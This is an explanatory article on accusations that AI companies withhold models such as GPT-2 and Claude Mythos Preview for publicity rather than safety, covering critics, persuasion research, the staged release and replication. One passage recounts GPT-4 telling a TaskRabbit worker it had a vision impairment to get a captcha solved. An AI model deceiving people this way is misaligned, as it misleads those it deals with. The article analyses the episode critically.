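# Accusations that AI models are withheld for hype rather than safety

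## What are companies accused of when they hold back an AI model?

AI companies sometimes withhold a finished model, or release only a weaker version, saying that people could use it to do serious harm. OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, did this in February 2019 with GPT-2, a program that writes text. Anthropic did it in the spring of 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds flaws in software. Both times, critics said that the warning was a sales pitch, or that the company was citing safety to hide some other interest.

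A company can hold back a model to different degrees. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called the weights, which for practical purposes are the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines, train it further and remove the developer's restrictions, and a developer that has published the weights cannot recover every copy.

Customers use most commercial models through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. The customer's request goes to the developer's servers, the model runs there, and only the answer comes back. This lets the developer charge for each request, watch for abuse, close accounts and keep the model's weights away from competitors.

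In a staged release, the developer publishes a smaller or weaker version, waits to see what people do with it, and publishes larger ones later, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. Under restricted access, only chosen partners may use the model. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson reported in The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* that Mythos was restricted to a few vetted companies, including Apple and Amazon.

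Accusations of hype tend to fail to separate the claim that a model is dangerous, the decision to withhold it and the way the company announces it. In the Mythos case, Anthropic claimed that the model could find serious flaws in widely used software, decided to give it to a few partners, and announced this with a blog post and what Olson calls a slick video. Someone could accept the claim and approve of the decision but dislike the video, or think the claim exaggerated but sincere. *Talking existential risk into being*, an academic analysis of the argument that AI could cause human extinction, uses the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's distinction between whether a statement is true, whether the speaker means it and whether it is right to say it. Proof of a bad motive would therefore not change whether the danger claim is true.

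### Four versions of the charge

The publicity charge is that a company calls a model dangerous to attract attention, customers or investors. An accuser would have to show that the company expected such a gain and that this expectation changed its behavior, for example by leading it to exaggerate the danger or hold back a model its own staff thought harmless. Heavy press coverage afterwards is weak evidence, since an honest warning about a dangerous product would also make news. Companies also don't produce the coverage alone. *Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026) examined company websites, the writings and interviews of prominent technology figures, and New York Times articles to see how ChatGPT became a sensation, and traced the hype to the interaction between well-placed promoters and a media frenzy.

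The secrecy charge is that companies cite safety as the reason for withholding what is commercially valuable. To support it, an accuser must show that the restriction does not fit that reason. Brian Merchant, then the technology columnist of the Los Angeles Times, made this argument in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Is OpenAI Cultivating Fear to Sell AI?* He said OpenAI treated the workings of GPT-4 as too dangerous for the public to see, while anyone could use the model for about 20 dollars a month. To prove the charge, he would also have to show that publication would have added little to the harm paying customers could already do. That is harder than it looks, because a developer can cut off an abusive customer but not a stranger who has the weights.

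Other critics accuse AI companies of seeking control over rivals and regulators. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* compares the heads of AI companies with those of tobacco firms, and connects their talk of existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival) with a political preference for voluntary rules and a weaker European AI Act. AlgorithmWatch thinks a secret plan is unlikely and that the executives probably saw that the story worked and kept promoting it. CMSWire's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* argues that fear of AI favours large technology firms over open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use, but adds that this may be inadvertent. An unintended benefit isn't evidence of motive, so critics would need to link a specific claim of danger to a specific rule that the company sought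 or escaped. Both articles discuss general talk of catastrophe rather than a decision to withhold a particular model.

The fourth suspicion is that the company lacks the computing power to serve the model. Every answer uses specialised chips, and a larger model generally needs more of them. A company that is short of chips may be unable to offer its best model at a price the public would pay, and citing danger sounds better than admitting a shortage. Figures for the company's computing capacity and the model's running costs at the time would be evidence. The suspicion would also be stronger if access widened as soon as new chips arrived, with no change in the safeguards.

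These versions of the accusation sometimes conflict. For example, a company that wants publicity has some reason to let many people try the model, which a company short of chips has reason to avoid. If an accuser switches versions whenever the evidence counts against one, nobody can check the accusation.

### How fear is supposed to sell

Merchant made the general argument in *Afraid of AI?*, published in the Los Angeles Times in March 2023. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had just said that he was "a little bit scared" of the technology his company was selling. Merchant argued that an executive would keep saying such things in public because they helped with marketing. In his account, ordinary users want to try a service that might change the world, perhaps all the more if it sounds alarming. Businesses, which he expected to provide most of OpenAI's income, fear that competitors will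 adopt the technology first. He drew on the historian David Noble, who found in his work on factory automation in the 1970s and 1980s that managers bought machines largely because they were afraid of missing out, regardless of what the machines proved to be worth.

The accusation relies on an inference from "dangerous" to "capable", which is sound for some dangers. A model that can find a zero-day vulnerability, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, has a skill that any security department would pay for. But a chatbot that gives bad medical advice is dangerous because it does its job poorly, and no one would advertise it that way. Companies that hold models back usually cite dangers that come from capability, so their warnings also describe what the product can do, whether or not the companies intend them to.

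Investors could draw the same inference. Hendrix suggested that the company could also tell them it needs more capital to develop the technology safely, and that its frankness about the risks is a reason to trust it with the money.

Merchant's argument needs an extra step to apply to a withheld model. In 2023 he complained that OpenAI was warning about its technology while selling it. A company that was truly worried, he wrote, would not put the product into a search engine used by billions. In the interview with Hendrix, he said that a controlled rollout, or more time with academic researchers, would have been more fitting. Restricted access looks rather like what he was asking for. Customers cannot buy a withheld model, so any gain has to come later or from elsewhere, through the company's other products, its next funding round or its reputation. Merchant thought OpenAI had gained in a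 similar way, because its early years of visible caution, when it showed off GPT-2 and kept the model from bad actors, had given it credibility that it later used to sell its products.

The wording of some claims about a model's danger invites the suspicion that they are hype. Quanta Magazine's April 2026 essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* revisits an episode in which GPT-4 hired a person through the errand service TaskRabbit to solve a captcha, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and told the worker that it had a vision impairment. OpenAI reported this in the model's system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards. The card left out that researchers had instructed the model to hire someone, given it an account and a false name, and nudged it when it lost track of the task. The essay argues that companies publish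 system cards voluntarily, and that a frightening one is better advertising than they could buy. The omission is documented, but the essay is guessing when it suggests that OpenAI left out these details for advertising, and it qualifies the suggestion with "perhaps".

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, accuses AI companies of distracting the public from the harm they are already doing. The BBC's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them* (April 2026), which includes Bender and the philosopher Shannon Vallor among the critics it features, reports the theory that people fixed on apocalypse overlook this harm. In remarks reproduced in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), Bender describes a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" and says the public is meant to forget environmental destruction and the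 exploitation of workers. Outsiders can test her claim that the companies' assertions of power lack support. Her claim about distraction would need evidence that people pay less attention to present harms when companies issue warnings, and the quoted remarks offer none.

Critics of companies' talk about AI dangers often use the word "criti-hype", which Lee Vinsel, a scholar of science and technology at Virginia Tech, coined in a 2021 essay. Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, defines it as criticism of a technology that both needs and feeds the hype about it. Sharma's example is Jeff Merkley, an American senator who worried that governments would use emotion-recognition software to identify dissidents with great accuracy. Sharma holds that the software cannot do what its makers promise, so the senator's alarm endorsed their marketing. The term was thus first used against critics. Vice's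 *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied it to the industry, remarking that people talk of ruin "when they're selling something". A critic can commit criti-hype just by believing the hype, but when a company is accused of it, it must also be shown that the company knew better. The label does not fit a warning about something the model can really do, even if the warning helps sales.

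### What research says about warnings that persuade

The argument also has a psychological half. Olson sums it up by saying that studies going back to the 1940s show a speaker can persuade better by admitting the weaknesses of a case, especially to educated or sceptical listeners. Researchers call such messages two-sided. The pooled results support the tactic less than her summary suggests. Outside advertising, a message that admits an objection and answers it is more persuasive than one that doesn't mention it, but a message that leaves the objection unanswered is less persuasive. In advertising, the few experiments on answered objections show no clear gain in credibility or persuasion. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that a persuader can make, including whether to use a one-sided or two-sided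 message. The typical average effect was a correlation of about 0.10, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and the range of results to expect from a further study generally included effects in the wrong direction. Two-sided messages may also increase trust without increasing sales. In a student thesis by Braatz, people who saw an invented influencer's two-sided Instagram post trusted its author more but were no more willing to buy.

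*Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time* (Steinhart, Carmon and Trope, 2013) provides the best experimental support for the idea that a warning can increase sales. The researchers showed 71 smokers an advertisement for a new cigarette brand, which included a health warning for half of them, and invited them to order packs. Among smokers promised delivery within a day, the warning cut the average order from 3.00 packs to 0.75. Among those who would wait three months, it raised the average from 0.87 to 5.16. Similar experiments with an artificial sweetener and a hair-loss drug, in which two weeks passed between the advertisement and the decision, found the same pattern. The researchers suggest that, with distance in time, the side effects become less prominent in people's minds but the advertiser still seems honest.

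These findings are limited evidence about withheld AI models, although withholding a model also puts time between the warning and the purchase. The groups were small, and orders varied widely within them. The warnings concerned harm to the buyer, while claims that an AI model is dangerous mostly concern harm to other people. Most participants in pilot studies also did not believe that an advertiser had given the warning voluntarily, but AI companies volunteer theirs.

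The few experiments on AI do not settle whether fear sells. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people discussed a personal dilemma with a chatbot designed to flatter them. A label disclosing the flattery slightly reduced their trust in the system's performance and their wish to return to it, by 0.11 and 0.15 of a standard deviation respectively. However, the label disclosed a defect, which does not imply that the system is powerful. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), an exploratory study by a secondary-school student, reports that some participants read AI disclaimers as a sign of honesty. No study found so far measures whether claiming a model is dangerous, or withholding it, brings an AI company more buyers or investors, although the marketing and finance literature may contain one. For now, "fear sells" is a plausible conjecture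 about the AI industry, with mixed support from other industries.

### The companies' reply

According to the BBC, technology leaders reply that they are only warning of an inevitable future and that safety is a top priority. Altman said the public should be glad he was afraid, because a person in his job who claimed to feel no fear would deserve no trust. Hendrix, a self-described sceptic, defended OpenAI more fully. He said the company had published research on disinformation and lost jobs and had gone out of its way to explain the dangers in public, whereas social media executives took about two decades and many congressional subpoenas to discuss the dangers of their products. No company can behave well if disclosing risks is treated as marketing and staying silent is treated as hiding something.

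AI companies also behave less uniformly than the accusation suggests. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told Wired in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon has called the fear of an AI overlord overhyped. Both companies sell AI on a vast scale, so if fear were plainly the better sales pitch, one would expect them to use it. However, a young company seeking attention may benefit from alarm that an established company would rather avoid because it has more to lose from regulation.

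A company can be both sincere and calculating when it holds back a model. Merchant told Hendrix that he did not know how conscious the strategy was, and that he did not think the people at OpenAI were necessarily acting with malice, since the prospect of a great deal of money was distorting enough. An engineer may press for restricted access because the test results frighten her, a finance director may welcome it because chips are scarce, and a publicist may then write the announcement to impress investors. The announcement would be partly marketing, but that would not make the test results less frightening.

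## Why was the partial release of GPT-2 called a publicity stunt?

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory, announced that it would not publish GPT-2 in full. GPT-2 is a language model, which learns to predict the next word of a text from the words before it. Given an opening sentence, it can add one likely word after another until it has filled a page. In the best-known sample, OpenAI's staff supplied two sentences about scientists discovering English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 continued them as a news story that included an evolutionary biologist called Jorge Pérez.

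OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), described GPT-2 as a "direct scale-up" of an earlier model, GPT. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, and OpenAI trained it on the text of 8 million web pages. It had more than ten times as many parameters as GPT and more than ten times as much training data.

OpenAI published a technical paper, code for generating text and a much smaller, 117-million-parameter version of the model. It withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. The researchers named four misuses that worried them: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, mass-producing abusive or fake social media posts, and mass-producing spam and phishing messages. They did not estimate how likely or serious any of them was. They also listed benefits, such as writing assistants and better speech recognition,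 and admitted that GPT-2 repeated itself and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. On familiar topics, it produced a reasonable sample about half the time.

The researchers called their decision an "experiment" and wrote that they were "not sure that it is the right decision today". They conceded that other researchers could reproduce the model and publish it. They hoped that fewer organisations would be able to do so at first, and that AI researchers would use the time to discuss publication norms, the field's customs about what to share and when. In the post, which ended with a job advertisement, OpenAI promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months but gave no date for releasing the model.

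### Where "too dangerous to release" came from

The phrase people remember, "too dangerous to release", appeared in press coverage but not in OpenAI's post. The Guardian ran Alex Hern's story that day under the headline *New AI fake text generator may be too dangerous to release, say creators* (2019). Wired left out the "may" and called GPT-2 the text generator "That's Too Dangerous to Make Public". Changelog's *A response to OpenAI's new dangerous text generator*, a short notice for software developers, attributed those words to "Wired's interpretation of OpenAI's statements". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later called a similar headline "overwrought".

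OpenAI also distanced itself from the phrase. According to The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*, the company said it had not meant to give journalists the impression that it knew this particular model was dangerous. It said it wasn't sure the model was safe and was more concerned about text generators in general.

The headline writers had some basis for their wording, however. OpenAI had said it was withholding the model because of "concerns about malicious applications". TechTalks' *Why OpenAI's fake news warnings are a bit overblown* repeats a remark that Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, made to MIT Technology Review that staff had quickly found they could generate "malicious-esque content quite easily". "May be too dangerous" is a fair summary of that, but "too dangerous" leaves out the doubt. The Next Web put part of the blame on OpenAI's email to journalists,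 half of which was about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of releasing AI systems in general, because readers could easily merge the two. Still, anyone who accused OpenAI of declaring its model too dangerous to release was attacking a stronger claim than its post made.

Within days, AI researchers accused OpenAI of a media stunt, according to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019). VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society* attributed the same view, in paraphrase, to François Chollet, who founded Keras, a popular software library for building neural networks. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed machine learning research at the chipmaker Nvidia, raised the accusation with Clark on Twitter. The machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton described their exchange in his essay *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria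 Ensues* (2019), which became one of the fullest statements of the critics' case. By his account, Anandkumar said OpenAI was using talk of danger as clickbait, and Clark answered that the company feared people would use the model to impersonate others and fabricate news.

### Was GPT-2 anything special?

Lipton thought GPT-2 was good but ordinary work. Other laboratories had been publishing large language models, including Google's BERT, for a year, and OpenAI had applied tools that were standard by then to a bigger collection of text. He expected a comparable result from any of "tens of equally strong" laboratories within a month or two, so he could not see what withholding the model would achieve.

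Another researcher made the objection in a sarcastic tweet, writing "So it's dangerous now" about GPT-2's results on a standard set of Wikipedia articles. The model had improved on the previous record by only 0.8 in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, answered this in *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019), published in The Gradient, an online magazine about AI. He pointed to LAMBADA, a test of whether a model can use a long passage to predict the next word. GPT-2 lowered the best perplexity on this test from 99 to 8.6, while people score 1 or 2. LAMBADA is the more relevant test, because a fake article has to stay on its subject for several paragraphs. GPT-2's gain on the Wikipedia articles was small, but the model it beat had been trained specially for them. However, a few per cent of that material overlapped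 with GPT-2's training data.

Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student at McGill University who had interned at OpenAI in 2017, agreed that the company had contributed no new algorithm. But he wrote in *OpenAI's GPT-2* that if he had shown a colleague the unicorn story the day before the announcement, the colleague would not have believed that a machine wrote it. Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, similarly argued in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that the hard part of technology is often showing that a problem can be solved at all.

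OpenAI itself called GPT-2 a scale-up and did not claim a breakthrough in method, so the objection that the model was merely an enlargement is weak. A propagandist needs convincing text, whether or not the algorithm behind it is new. Toby Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis that draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, points out that the field moves in small steps, which makes it hard to say which paper or model introduces a new risk. If being a small step were enough to make a model safe to publish, a laboratory could never justify withholding one, however capable the latest in the series had become.

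Some critics objected, more convincingly, that GPT-2 wrote too poorly to do much harm. Hugh Zhang, an editor of The Gradient, argued this in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), the article Zelikman was replying to. He noted that the unicorns in GPT-2's well-known sample have one horn in one sentence and four in the next. He also suspected that the absurd subject made the sample seem better, since readers who accept talking unicorns will forgive other nonsense. He thought none of the published samples was good enough for a malicious person to use directly. TechTalks added that propagandists already have enough text but need either outlets that people trust or thousands of accounts that a social network will not recognise as fake, and that GPT-2 supplied neither. Anandkumar told Axios that "we're still very far away from the risks".

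Zelikman replied that a campaign of fake comments needs neither long texts nor consistent ones. He cited the fake public comments supporting the American government's repeal of its net neutrality rules, which observers could identify because they all followed nearly the same pattern. A model like GPT-2 could word each comment differently. Lipton accepted that text generators posed some danger to society, and had thought so since 2015, when he trained a network to fabricate product reviews, but he disputed that GPT-2 had changed the situation. In February 2019, both sides had little evidence beyond samples.

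### What could a delay achieve?

Howard tried to estimate how long it would be before others had the model. OpenAI had trained the original GPT on eight graphics processors for a month. GPT-2 had ten times as many parameters, so he reckoned it would need about 80 processors for a month. Amazon rented out eight-processor servers for $7.34 an hour, or about $5,300 a month, so ten servers would cost around $50,000. He doubled that to about $100,000 to allow for trial and error. A patient group could instead buy eight processors and a machine to hold them for about $20,000 and train the model over ten months.

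He concluded from this that others would probably need at least a couple of months to copy GPT-2, which gave everyone some "breathing room" to prepare. But he also concluded that $100,000 would deter small organisations and volunteers, whom he expected to do much of the work of detecting and countering propaganda, and not a foreign government that wanted to influence an election. He considered such election interference the most likely serious misuse.

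Anandkumar said that OpenAI's approach would hurt students and academics with few resources, while doing little to stop malicious people from rebuilding the model. Sam Bowman of New York University told Axios that it was a "worst-of-both-worlds compromise" that slowed research and brought no real long-term gain in safety. Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2019), researchers at the software company Salesforce, noted in *Pretrained AI Models* that knowing something can be done often spurs others more than a description of how to do it. If they were right, OpenAI's loud announcement may have encouraged the copying it was meant to postpone. Salesforce had published the weights of a rival model that year, which gave it its own reasons to play down the value of restraint.

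OpenAI had called the partial release an experiment in "responsible disclosure". In computer security, this means that someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker first and the public later, once the maker has had time to fix it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, objected to the comparison because with GPT-2 there was no maker to notify and no fix to wait for, and OpenAI had set no date for publication. The EFF thought delay would increase the danger, because powerful institutions would rebuild the model while everyone else remained ignorant of it. Howard found the comparison more useful. He wrote that nobody can prepare without a warning, and he did not want the field to accept sudden releases as normal.

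Zhang thought secrecy was the wrong defence against this kind of technology. Unlike knowing about nuclear weapons, which protects nobody from fallout, knowing about Photoshop makes people doubt a photograph of Vladimir Putin riding a bear. He therefore thought as many people as possible needed to see what text generators could do, though he would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a release date. Zelikman doubted that people could get used to fake text in the same way, since they communicate mostly in words and use pictures as support. If they could no longer assume that a person had written what they read online, they might have to give up anonymity or trust only a small circle.

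A reader of Lipton's blog pointed out that OpenAI had already addressed the complaint about copying by admitting that others would catch up and saying it wanted time for a discussion. Lipton replied that trying to address an objection is not the same as answering it convincingly, and that a "PR stunt" was the wrong way to start a serious discussion.

The argument from copying is weak evidence about motive, though. A useless precaution suggests a hidden purpose only if the people who took it knew it was useless. OpenAI said it wanted to gain some time, and judging by Howard's figures, it could expect to gain a few months. Critics could reasonably think this did not justify the harm to research, but they would then be accusing OpenAI of poor judgment rather than dishonesty.

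### Reporters before researchers

The way OpenAI announced GPT-2 gave the critics better evidence. It had emailed selected journalists in advance, on condition that they publish nothing before an agreed time, and had let some of them try the full model. Lipton noticed that the big stories appeared at the same time as OpenAI's own post. Matt Gardner, a researcher in the field, tweeted "Yes, they intentionally blew it up" and said he knew of no researcher who had seen the large model before the announcement, although journalists had.

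The EFF complained that OpenAI had listed general risks without publishing anything like a rigorous assessment, and had given independent researchers no way to make one. A columnist for The Guardian was telling readers to brace for the robot apocalypse, but without such an assessment it was hard for anyone to say "how advanced or scary" GPT-2 really was.

This criticism can be partly answered. The Next Web, which accused OpenAI of manipulating the press "whether intentional or not", also described the advance email as normal practice. OpenAI had not ignored academics entirely, since it thanked several outsiders for comments on drafts of the post, including Sam Bowman, who apparently then criticised the decision to Axios. But commenting on a draft is much less than testing a model. OpenAI researchers Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage said after the announcement that the company had considered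 giving vetted researchers access. OpenAI started such a programme that May, but it could have offered a few university laboratories the same early look it gave reporters.

OpenAI could also argue that it needed publicity to warn the public. A member of its policy team told Shevlane that AI researchers were key to deciding what to publish, but perhaps not the people to solve the wider problem of misuse. Journalists were an obvious way to reach everyone else. Some people who supported the decision still disliked the publicity. The day after the announcement, Howard wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model. The following week, he told Axios that OpenAI "did the right thing here, even if they communicated it sub-optimally".

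The press campaign shows that OpenAI wanted a great deal of attention, but so would people who sincerely hoped to start a public debate.

### OpenAI's record and its reasons

Lipton argued that OpenAI had a history of using its blog to publicize immature work and play up its safety aspects. His example was a finding about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward. OpenAI had shown that a program rewarded for the wrong thing will learn behaviour its makers do not want. Lipton thought this unsurprising, but the New York Times had covered it. He also blamed the newspapers, where overworked journalists relied on the blogs of famous laboratories for stories they knew would find readers.

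OpenAI's record also contains evidence against the accusation. In its 2018 charter, published nearly a year before the GPT-2 announcement, the company wrote that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce what it published. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the same year to which OpenAI staff contributed alongside academics at Oxford and Cambridge, asked whether researchers should sometimes delay publication for security reasons. So OpenAI did not invent the principle to publicise GPT-2, though it may still have picked a convenient occasion to apply it.

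Lipton thought it possible that "both sides have an element of truth". He wrote that OpenAI's people often spoke about AI falling into the wrong hands and could well have been alarmed by the fake articles GPT-2 produced. He also believed that Anandkumar's accusation fitted the company's past behaviour.

Observers disagreed about what OpenAI stood to gain. TechTalks declined to accuse it of creating hype, reasoning that a nonprofit was not trying to sell its results. Lowe drew the opposite conclusion from OpenAI's nonprofit status, because nonprofits depend on donations and publicity probably brings in more of them. The TechTalks argument soon became outdated, because OpenAI was moving away from its nonprofit form in 2019 and raising capital. Shevlane notes this change and says onlookers assumed that OpenAI had sounded the alarm to attract corporate investors. Lowe said that "we don't" know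 whether influence and money were the main motive. He found OpenAI's stated concern easy to believe, but admitted that this was because he knew many of the people.

Shevlane interviewed a senior member of OpenAI, whom he calls Cameron. Cameron remembered people telling him not to release the model before the American midterm elections of November 2018. That winter he used it to generate false news about Theresa May and Brexit, and posted the results to colleagues, who became more worried. He said that OpenAI withheld the model partly because it might be misused and partly as "a symbolic thing", to show that a laboratory could depart from the custom of publishing everything. He said OpenAI wanted to do this while the stakes were still low enough for it to "seem like a big joke", so that the field would be ready when it mattered.

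Competition with Google also affected the decision. In January 2019, Google researchers had published a blog post about a related model and listed generating "realistic, long articles" among its exciting applications. Cameron and his colleagues concluded that others would soon start discussing the subject and that OpenAI should try to "frame this" first.

Cameron gave this account a year or more after the event, and he had a reputation to protect. But someone who only wanted to make OpenAI look good would probably not have volunteered that the decision was partly symbolic, or that a rival's plans had influenced it. If he is right, OpenAI was seeking publicity, at least for its views on publication. For the publicity charge to hold, OpenAI must also have shaped its warning to win customers or investors, and the interviews do not settle whether it did.

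Zelikman openly defended seeking attention, under the heading "Legislation Needs Hype". He argued that lawmakers and researchers would not deal with the problem unless forced to, and that a flat refusal to publish made more of an impression than a delay of a few months. He also argued that it was better to have the debate over a model with limited consequences than to wait for a worse one.

### Why researchers suspected a hidden motive

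In 2019, machine learning researchers were expected to publish their papers at once and put their code and trained models online for anyone to download, even though companies in most industries keep their best work private. Google had released BERT this way only months earlier. Axios reported that no major research organisation was previously known to have kept AI work secret for safety reasons.

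Researchers had practical reasons for valuing this custom. A published model lets others check that it performs as its makers claim, and lets them build on it without starting again. Zhang wrote that anyone with an internet connection could read the same research as a Stanford professor and run experiments for a few cents an hour. The EFF saw openness as a counterweight to money. Only a few organisations could afford to train the largest models, and private companies already had commercial reasons to keep data and code to themselves, so the expectation that everyone would publish was one of the few pressures on them to share. If OpenAI could excuse itself by mentioning danger, others might follow. (Later OpenAI models did stay closed, and safety was among the reasons given.)

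The custom also affected how researchers understood the warning. Researchers compete for credit for being first to do something new, and those at universities already resented the large companies for marketing their papers better and collecting more citations. Shevlane explains that a new and powerful capability is grounds for both praise and alarm. When OpenAI said that GPT-2 could do something risky that earlier models could not, other researchers took this as a claim to a breakthrough. They could not test the claim because OpenAI had withheld the full model. A doctoral student at Berkeley told Shevlane that he tended to doubt other people's advances unless he could probe them and build on them himself.

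Researchers also worried that the headlines would harm their field. Many believed that inflated promises about AI had led to disappointment and lost funding several times before. One compared overstating what AI can do to running up credit card debt that the whole industry would have to repay. In their view, a laboratory that frightened the public for its own benefit would damage the whole field's reputation.

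OpenAI's name added to the hostility, and one Twitter user suggested that it rename itself "AIGatekeeper". Lowe thought that the name, the media attention and the link to Elon Musk, a founder who had already left, had together produced "a particular kind of hatred". He wrote that many researchers saw OpenAI as self-righteous, as obsessed with science-fiction dangers or as a vehicle for Musk's ego. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, had asked on Twitter whether people should stop having babies, since every new human might spread fake news. Lowe was disappointed by the sarcasm of prominent scientists because students would learn from it that the social effects of their work were a joke.

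The critics had interests of their own. LeCun and Anandkumar held senior posts at companies with large AI research programmes, and Facebook was already under attack for spreading false news. Academics wanted GPT-2 partly because a paper about a famous new model is good for a career. Shevlane observes that researchers tend to respond to worries about research by proposing more research, which they are trained and rewarded to do. These interests do not make their complaints about access less valid. People outside OpenAI could not properly judge its warning without the full model, and the quickest way to get one was to build it, as several groups did within months.

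## Did GPT-2's full release prove the critics right?

OpenAI published the full GPT-2 on 5 November 2019, almost nine months after first withholding it. The company reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and Sam Altman later called the original worry "misplaced" in *Our principles* (2026). Critics who had called the partial release a publicity stunt could take both statements as vindication, although some of their claims about GPT-2 proved more accurate than others.

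### Four sizes in nine months

In February 2019 OpenAI released only the smallest of GPT-2's four versions and set no timetable for the rest. (It first gave this version's size as 117 million parameters and later as 124 million, and it also revised the other sizes slightly.) By early May it had chosen a staged release and published a medium version with 355 million parameters. Packt Hub (2019) reported that OpenAI was also sharing the two larger versions with partners in AI and security who were working to prepare society for such models. Everyone else got a collection of text written by the larger models and a basic program for detecting it.

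A third version, with 774 million parameters, followed on 20 August. OpenAI said it had spent the time since May studying the model's possible misuses and benefits with partners and other researchers. By then, four institutions were examining both this version and the unreleased full model. OpenAI planned to publish the full model within a few months but, unlike in February, named two things that could change its plans, a partner's findings and malicious use of the 774-million version.

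Synced (2019) reported that OpenAI released the full 1.5-billion-parameter model and its code on 5 November. OpenAI hoped the full model would help researchers detect GPT-2's output. It also cited the lack of known misuse and a survey in which readers found the full model's text only slightly more credible than the previous version's. Other organisations had released larger language models since August, so withholding GPT-2 no longer kept anyone from getting a text generator of this size. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule anyway to give future developers a complete example of a staged release.

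The last months of withholding GPT-2 were partly a demonstration of how to handle high-stakes research. OpenAI's Jack Clark openly acknowledged this, telling MIT Technology Review that the field would one day need many past examples, and that if none existed, "you have to generate" them. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His own institute had adopted a staged release for Grover, a similar model.

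### Could GPT-2 fool readers?

Some critics had argued that GPT-2 wrote too badly to do much harm. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University tested how believable its news articles were. In one group of readers, 72 per cent judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. To imitate a disinformation campaign, a person had generated the samples and chosen which ones to show.

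For the November release, OpenAI's partners at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of text from three of GPT-2's four versions. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the full model 6.91.

These results weaken the argument that GPT-2 was too clumsy to deceive anyone. Hugh Zhang had dismissed the published samples as too poor to use, but a propagandist can discard the bad ones. However, the ratings did not measure whether the articles changed readers' opinions or votes, and a reader can find an article credible without being swayed by it.

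The scores also weaken OpenAI's case for holding back the full model until November. From 20 August anyone could download a model whose text was only 0.19 points less credible than the full model's, so the delay after that cannot have denied propagandists much. Even the medium version, public since May, scored less than a point below the full model. OpenAI itself wrote that the small difference made it more inclined to release the full model. It knew the difference was small only because it had versions of different sizes to compare, which is some support for releasing them in stages.

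### Would anyone have noticed misuse?

OpenAI looked for signs that people were planning or carrying out abuse of GPT-2. It found some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing, which require many messages because few succeed, but no code or instructions for doing so and no actual cases. It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism showed that misuse was possible. They fine-tuned GPT-2, training it further on selected texts, to produce propaganda for white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. But the researchers made the propaganda themselves, so their work doesn't show that any extremists used GPT-2 this way.

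If someone had flooded a website with GPT-2's text, the site's operators might well have missed it. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95 per cent of the full model's output, and said this was not accurate enough to use alone. In August it had estimated that a practical detector would need to be right 99.9 to 99.99 per cent of the time. If 10,000 of a million posts are machine-written and a detector errs on 5 per cent of posts of either kind, it will catch 9,500 of the fakes but also flag 49,500 posts that people wrote, or about five in six of all the posts it flags. With an error rate of 0.1 per cent, people will have written about one in eleven of the flagged posts.

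Detectors were more accurate when OpenAI trained them on text produced in a variety of ways, and less accurate on text from larger or fine-tuned language models. OpenAI published its detector to help researchers, but admitted that this would also help people evade it.

OpenAI could not watch the model being used, either, so once it had published GPT-2, it could learn of abuse only if abusers talked about their work or someone else caught them. In a later comment to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, OpenAI wrote that it had disrupted groups using its newer models to assist in cyberattacks, and that this would have been impossible had the weights been widely available. The argument suits OpenAI's business, since it sells access to models whose weights it keeps, but OpenAI is right about what a developer can see.

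### The people who rebuilt it

The critics' prediction that others would copy GPT-2 is easier to check. In early June 2019, Connor Leahy, a computer science undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the same design. He said he would publish it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

Leahy's *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) describes how he did it. He had taught himself machine learning and had never worked with this type of model. Google lent him its specialised AI chips for free through a research programme, and staff usually gave him more when he told them he had run short. The training took about a week, on a machine he believed was more powerful than OpenAI's. He estimated that he worked 200 hours on the project, mostly in April and May, and he spent €600 to €800 of his own money on collecting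 data and running tests.

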